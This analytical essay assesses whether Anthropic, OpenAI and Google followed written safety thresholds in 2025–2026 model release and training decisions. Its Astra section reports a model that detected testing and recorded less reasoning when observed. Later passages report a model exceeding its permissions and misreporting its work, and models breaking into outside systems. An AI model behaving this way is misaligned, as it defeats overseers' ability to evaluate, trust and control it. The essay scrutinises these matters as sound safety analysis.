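Outsiders usually have to judge a developer's decision before any auditor or court has examined it. A company that announces it is holding a model back may be following its own rule, responding to a new concern or delaying because the product isn't ready, and the announcement can sound much the same in each case. Five questions help to distinguish these reasons.

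1. Did the developer write and date the threshold before it had the result?
2. Did the evidence reach the threshold, and who did the measuring?
3. Did the developer take the required action in time?
4. What did the decision cost the developer?
5. What would have counted as breaking the rule?

Companies rarely answer the last question in public. But if nothing a company could have done would have broken a rule, its good conduct can't show that it kept the rule.

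If a developer stops because a written threshold requires it, that is some evidence of what it will do the next time a result reaches that threshold. Stopping because its leaders are worried may protect people just as well, but then its next decision depends on whether they are still worried. The table applies the questions to eight decisions.

| Decision | Threshold written first? | Reached, and by whose measure? | Action in time? | Cost | What would have broken the rule? |
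|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic puts Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards, May 2025 | Yes | Possibly, by Anthropic's tests | Yes, at launch | Building and running the safeguards | Releasing it without them |
| Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to partners, April 2026 | No, not for hacking | No threshold to reach | No action required | Part of a lead of several months, by its chief executive's estimate | Nothing |
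| OpenAI classes GPT-6 Astra as Critical and stages its release, August–September 2026 | Yes, in April 2025 | Yes, by OpenAI's judgment | Partly; some work continued | Paused training and a delay to its largest run | Further development with no adequate safeguards specified |
| OpenAI pauses training, August and September 2026 | No | Incidents prompted the pauses | After the incidents | Weeks of training | Nothing |
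| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Only a general promise | It fell short, by OpenAI's judgment | Yes, before public release | A launch planned for October | Hard to say, because the promise had no level |
| Google restricts Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Google had thresholds, but their role is unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic delays pretraining and pauses general releases, November 2026 | No, it had just raised its standard | Its protection fell short, by its own judgment | Yes, by its own timetable | At least six weeks, and staff moved to safety work | Going ahead before Anthropic was satisfied |
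| Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait, November 2026 | Yes, for future models | Not yet tested | Not yet tested | Two weeks' use of each new model in some research | Using the model for that research too early |

### Two decisions under written thresholds

Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model had crossed the weapons threshold that required them, according to CNBC's *Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures*. This is a sensible way to handle an unclear result. Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 without those safeguards.

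The case looks less clear-cut to a reader who checks older versions of the policy as well as the one in force. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3, but it dropped that promise in 2024, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported.

Astra is harder to judge. OpenAI defined its Critical threshold for hacking more than a year before Astra's results. When it announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold, it stopped only some internal work, although its framework required it to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, four days before it formally placed Astra at the Critical level.

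None of this clearly broke the rule, because OpenAI could argue that it had specified the safeguards by then, or that the duty began on 1 September. But a duty that starts only when a company admits to a result gives the company a reason to delay admitting it. A better rule would start the duty on the day the company can no longer exclude the result.

OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected organisations on 3 September and planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT customers within days. That gave outsiders little time to find problems before the wider release, so the staging matters less than OpenAI's decision to keep the most advanced hacking functions for a smaller group.

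*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, questions whether OpenAI should have released Astra. In its account, about half the time Astra detected that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The researchers running the tests told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

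These findings cast little doubt on the Critical classification, because a model that hides its abilities will score too low, and OpenAI still judged that Astra had crossed the threshold. The greater doubt is whether OpenAI could know how the model would behave after release. But the framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and leaves the decision to OpenAI's leaders, so releasing Astra despite the researchers' uncertainty didn't break a stated rule.

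### Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, its policy had no threshold for hacking, so releasing the model to everyone that day would not have broken a rule on hacking. Anthropic chose to restrict it. Partners used the model to find and close security flaws, and Anthropic still hadn't released it widely when Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* appeared in June.

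The restriction still seems to have reduced Anthropic's lead over its competitors. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post otherwise scathing about the company, quotes him. This is his own estimate, made shortly before the company sold shares to the public, but it is plausible because OpenAI released the comparable GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

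Defenders had 12 weeks from the announcement to the end of June, less than "February to June" suggests. That is half the 24-week head start that worked best for two software flaws in the simulation by Landolt and colleagues. Tech Trenches also claims that an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement.

The cost is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders took the danger seriously. It is weaker evidence of how they would treat the next model that is good at hacking, because they would have to make that judgment again, perhaps with a smaller lead to give up.

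### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI paused training twice in this period. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported that the first pause affected Astra and lasted a little more than two weeks. The newspaper also described OpenAI's largest planned run as still on hold in mid-September, but OpenAI says that hold ended on 28 August. In September, the company suspended work on its most advanced new models because it was concerned that its safeguards were inadequate. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

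Incidents prompted these pauses, and no threshold had specified in advance which incidents would require a pause or how long it would last. A company that waits for an incident learns of the danger after the damage has begun, then decides for itself how serious the incident was. OpenAI could use the experience to set a threshold that states what it will do next time. For example, it could promise to stop the affected training run within an hour if an agent reaches an outside system without permission, and restart it only after an outside evaluator has tested the fix.

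OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped the plan in late September. Infostart's *Leállították az új AI bevezetését, ijesztő dolgok derültek ki* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, as saying that the model fell short in keeping to its scope and permissions and in telling users what work it had done.

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite testers' doubts, and later promised to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch. This time its own researchers raised the concerns, according to KTVU, and the company held the model back. That is some evidence that the promise changed its behaviour, though fear of another public failure could explain the decision equally well. A published limit, such as the maximum share of test tasks in which a model may exceed its permissions, would help to show which explanation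 is right.

The model's later status is less certain. Discussing Anthropic's prospectus after it was published on 26 October, Mowshowitz looked ahead in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* to GPT-6.2 Astra as OpenAI's next serious competitor. This suggests that OpenAI would replace GPT-6.1 Astra instead of repairing and releasing it, but it is one observer's expectation. In November, OpenAI arranged for METR to examine its largest reinforcement learning run, so it did expect to train on a large scale again.

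### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access to it at first. According to Mowshowitz, the model was still in its evaluation period about a month later. Google's April 2026 framework contained thresholds and earlier warning levels, so there were written rules that could have applied.

Those rules may not have caused the restriction, because companies also limit new models when they lack computing capacity, want feedback from a few customers or have not finished the product. Google could clarify the cause by stating which threshold or warning level Argon reached, on which test and when, and what would end the restriction. Without that information, counting Argon as an example of a threshold holding would give Google credit it may not deserve.

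Google kept up its overall pace of releases, rolling out four frontier models in the Gemini 4 family between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker notes. In September one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, or AI that helps build better AI. A careful company can release several models in a month if they pass its tests, but Google's pace also shows what Anthropic was giving up by waiting.

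### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

On 30 November, Amodei described three voluntary restrictions. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had paused the general release of new frontier models. After training each model that advances the frontier, it would also wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable.

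Amodei said pretraining was late because Anthropic had recently decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in full. He added that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. By his account, the delay came from a recent decision to be more cautious rather than from a threshold set long before.

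Anthropic raised its standard and is waiting for its practice to catch up, which is the opposite of eroding goals and counts in its favour. But outsiders cannot tell how far the standard rose. Anthropic will also judge for itself whether its progress by January is satisfactory, and will extend the delay if it is not.

January will therefore be a better test than November was. If Anthropic published its requirements before it knew whether it would meet them, the new standard would become a real threshold. It might require, for example, that the whole training run take place on its most secure computers, or that an outside team try for two weeks to steal the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and fail. A further delay because Anthropic had not met one of these requirements would be much stronger evidence than the first delay that it holds to its thresholds.

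Anthropic says that in the meantime it has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It says it is also replacing outside software with its own and improving its training data to make models better aligned. This is real work, but the number of fixes doesn't show how many serious flaws remain.

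Anthropic's release pause received less attention. The company will hold back some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard, Business Today reported. It also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Such a delay can slow a developer's research even if customers don't notice it.

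However, Anthropic kept selling its recent models during the pause while holding back some newer ones. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches.

The 14-day wait is the only one of the three measures with a fixed length. It is short, but it would slow development more if new models sped up research more. Suppose, with invented figures, that each new model makes capability research 10% faster than the previous model did. A developer that waited 14 days to use the new model would lose about 1.4 days of progress. If each new model doubled the speed instead, the same wait would lose 14 days of progress.

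The exemption for safety and security work is harder to police, because that work can begin as soon as Anthropic approves a model for internal use. A team that uses the model to improve monitoring might also discover how to train a better model. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's essay doesn't say whether anyone will check that the 14-day wait is observed or record which projects used the model. Anthropic could make breaches visible by logging every use during the wait and letting METR's team inspect the log.

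### What the delays could cost

The prospectus that Anthropic published before its share sale gives some idea of the commercial pressure. More than 80% of the previous quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Less than that would disappear without new models, because many customers who switch to Anthropic's newest version would have kept paying for the previous one. But some would leave if a rival's model were better or cheaper, and Anthropic had already cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September.

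The release pause probably reduces revenue sooner than the pretraining delay does, because it holds back models that Anthropic has already trained. A model that starts pretraining in January still needs more training and testing before Anthropic can sell it, so the later start would reduce sales only months afterwards, by an amount that would depend on what rivals had released by then. If the nearest American rival were three months behind, a six-week delay would use up almost half of Anthropic's lead.

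Anthropic's computing contracts add to the pressure. The company owes about $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz, and cannot cancel most of the agreements. Spread evenly, that is roughly $5 billion to $7 billion every six weeks. Anthropic can still use the machines during the delay to serve customers and to run the smaller-scale research that Business Today says will continue, so only part of this money is wasted. The company also had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could afford to wait.

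Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and Mathur reports that it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Mowshowitz gives a total workforce of about 5,300, so the second group is roughly 2% of the company, but probably a much larger share of the people who can train a frontier model.

The prospectus warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and, as Yeni Şafak reported, that safety measures might make Anthropic's models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. But Mowshowitz thought it understated Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He concluded from it that the company would accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but would slow development only if the whole industry did. The announcement five weeks later went somewhat further, since Anthropic delayed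 a training run without waiting for rivals.

Mowshowitz also read the prospectus as making self-improving AI central to Anthropic's business and warning that the company would lose to its rivals without it. David Hsu of the Wharton School, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, saw a conflict between asking investors to fund such a race and acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. A 14-day wait only slightly limits such a plan, and Anthropic will be under the most pressure to drop the wait when self-improvement starts to work well.

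Investors can't easily force Anthropic to drop its restrictions, because the founders control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. But according to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Resistance to commercial pressure therefore depends heavily on the founders, who own shares themselves.

### The share price on the day of the delay

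Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after an offering that raised $81 billion. They rose 15.9% to $106.45 on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise may mean that investors rewarded caution, or at least did not mind it, but it does not establish either.

One day's rise in the share price can't prove this. The price had been unstable since the first day of trading, when the company's value reached $2 trillion before settling at around $1.3 trillion, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported. Tech Trenches adds that MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day. Funds that copy those indexes would have had to buy the shares whatever they thought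 of the essay. Tech Trenches also reports that the shares were up about 7% in the morning, when the delay made headlines, so more than half of the day's rise came later.

Investors may also have known about the delay already. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the prospectus of 26 October disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft. Tech Trenches takes this to be the same delay. The dates fit, but Amodei's essay gave alignment as a second purpose, so Anthropic may have extended the original delay or added a reason for it.

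If it is the same delay, Anthropic decided on it before its shares began trading and disclosed it to investors as a risk, so a careful investor would have taken it into account weeks before 30 November. The essay could still have moved the price by making investors expect new laws that would burden Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, or by persuading them that its next model would be exceptionally powerful. The price alone is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

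A favourable reaction from investors would also make the delay weaker evidence that Anthropic sacrificed anything. If investors paid more for the shares because Anthropic waited, then waiting helped its owners, and a less cautious company might have done the same. Outsiders would learn more about how firmly Anthropic holds to its standards if it continued a delay that was lowering its share price.

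### Doubts among employees

Employees can see more than investors can, and some have been more worried than the share price might suggest. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Alberto credits the resignation with bringing worries about safety into the mainstream in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. NDTV reported that Coxon gave up money by leaving before his equity vested, which makes his doubts harder to dismiss as publicity.

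One resignation doesn't show what most employees think. At Anthropic, 533 people had signed the July letter asking for tools to slow AI development, but a person can sign such a letter and still trust the company's decisions. It would be more useful to survey staff anonymously every year on whether they believe a safety objection would delay a release, and to publish the results with the response rate.

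OpenAI's experience also suggests that whether employees' doubts matter is better judged by what happens after they object than by how many are worried. Its testers raised concerns about GPT-4o, but these changed nothing before the launch. OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns.

### Delays as publicity

Tech Trenches has a simpler explanation for Anthropic's announcements, arguing that the company talks about danger when it has something to sell. Amodei published his first pacing essay on 12 September, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days later. He published the second essay 11 days after the stock-market debut. Alberto had already found that reactions to the September essay ranged from calling it a marketing ploy before the share sale to saying its proposal did far too little.

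The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic had so many launches and financial events that autumn. Tech Trenches mentions the release of Opus 5.5, the prospectus, the November model releases and the debut. Of the 91 days from 1 September to 30 November, 70 fell within 11 days of at least one of these four events. An essay published on a random day would therefore have had a 77% chance of falling that close to one, and two such essays would both have done so about 59% of the time.

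Tech Trenches makes a better point, that outsiders can't verify the delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had merely finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computers for the next stage of their training. If so, the "delay" might be little more than a normal gap between training runs.

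Other commenters gave reasons to believe the company. One pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers to safety work, which a publicity exercise would not need. Another argued that an insider would expose a fake delay. A third thought that lying would lose Anthropic too much trust for too little gain. Tech Trenches itself accepts that the company probably moved the start date, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

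None of these replies shows how far the delay set Anthropic back, but the six METR employees embedded at Anthropic could help find out. Their work is separate from the review for which METR had access from August to October. They could compare internal plans from before the delay with the date training starts, then report how many weeks training was delayed and whether the computers were ready, without revealing anything about the model. The same check would show whether Anthropic had already planned the gap.

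A decision can be good publicity and still reduce risk. Amodei has said he hopes that responsible practices will attract staff and customers, and that rivals will copy them to compete. If so, publicity helps caution spread. But companies may copy only what looks responsible from outside, such as an announced delay, and neglect dull work that nobody can see.

In his reply to the November essay, Mowshowitz says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see. We therefore can't infer much about how the company usually behaves from a few celebrated sacrifices.

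OpenAI also said publicly on 30 November that it would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than lose control of it. Tech Trenches notes that this commitment came with no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. It is much harder to check than the 14-day wait, because no near-term release or training decision could clearly break it.

### The decisions nobody announces

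The public record is also a biased sample. A company that holds back a model can publicise the decision in an essay or a news story, while a company that decides a model is just below a threshold usually mentions it deep in a technical report, if at all. Suppose one developer faces 40 close decisions, holds back four models and announces all four delays, while another faces 40, holds back 12 and announces none. The first will look more cautious, although it held back a third as many models.

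Developers also have reasons to hide delays. They may not want rivals to know that a training run is late, or investors to know that a product has a fault. Anthropic was already withholding Mythos in February, two months before it announced the model. Only a complete list of close decisions, including approvals, would show how often a threshold changed what a company did.

The release of Mythos 5.2 on 9 November deserves the same scrutiny as the delays. It came one day before Anthropic disclosed that it had met its research threshold, and the company was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 had met it too. The policy did not require a pause, so the release was not a breach on that ground. Even so, an evaluator would learn more about how Anthropic behaves near a threshold from the internal records of that release than from the new date for pretraining.
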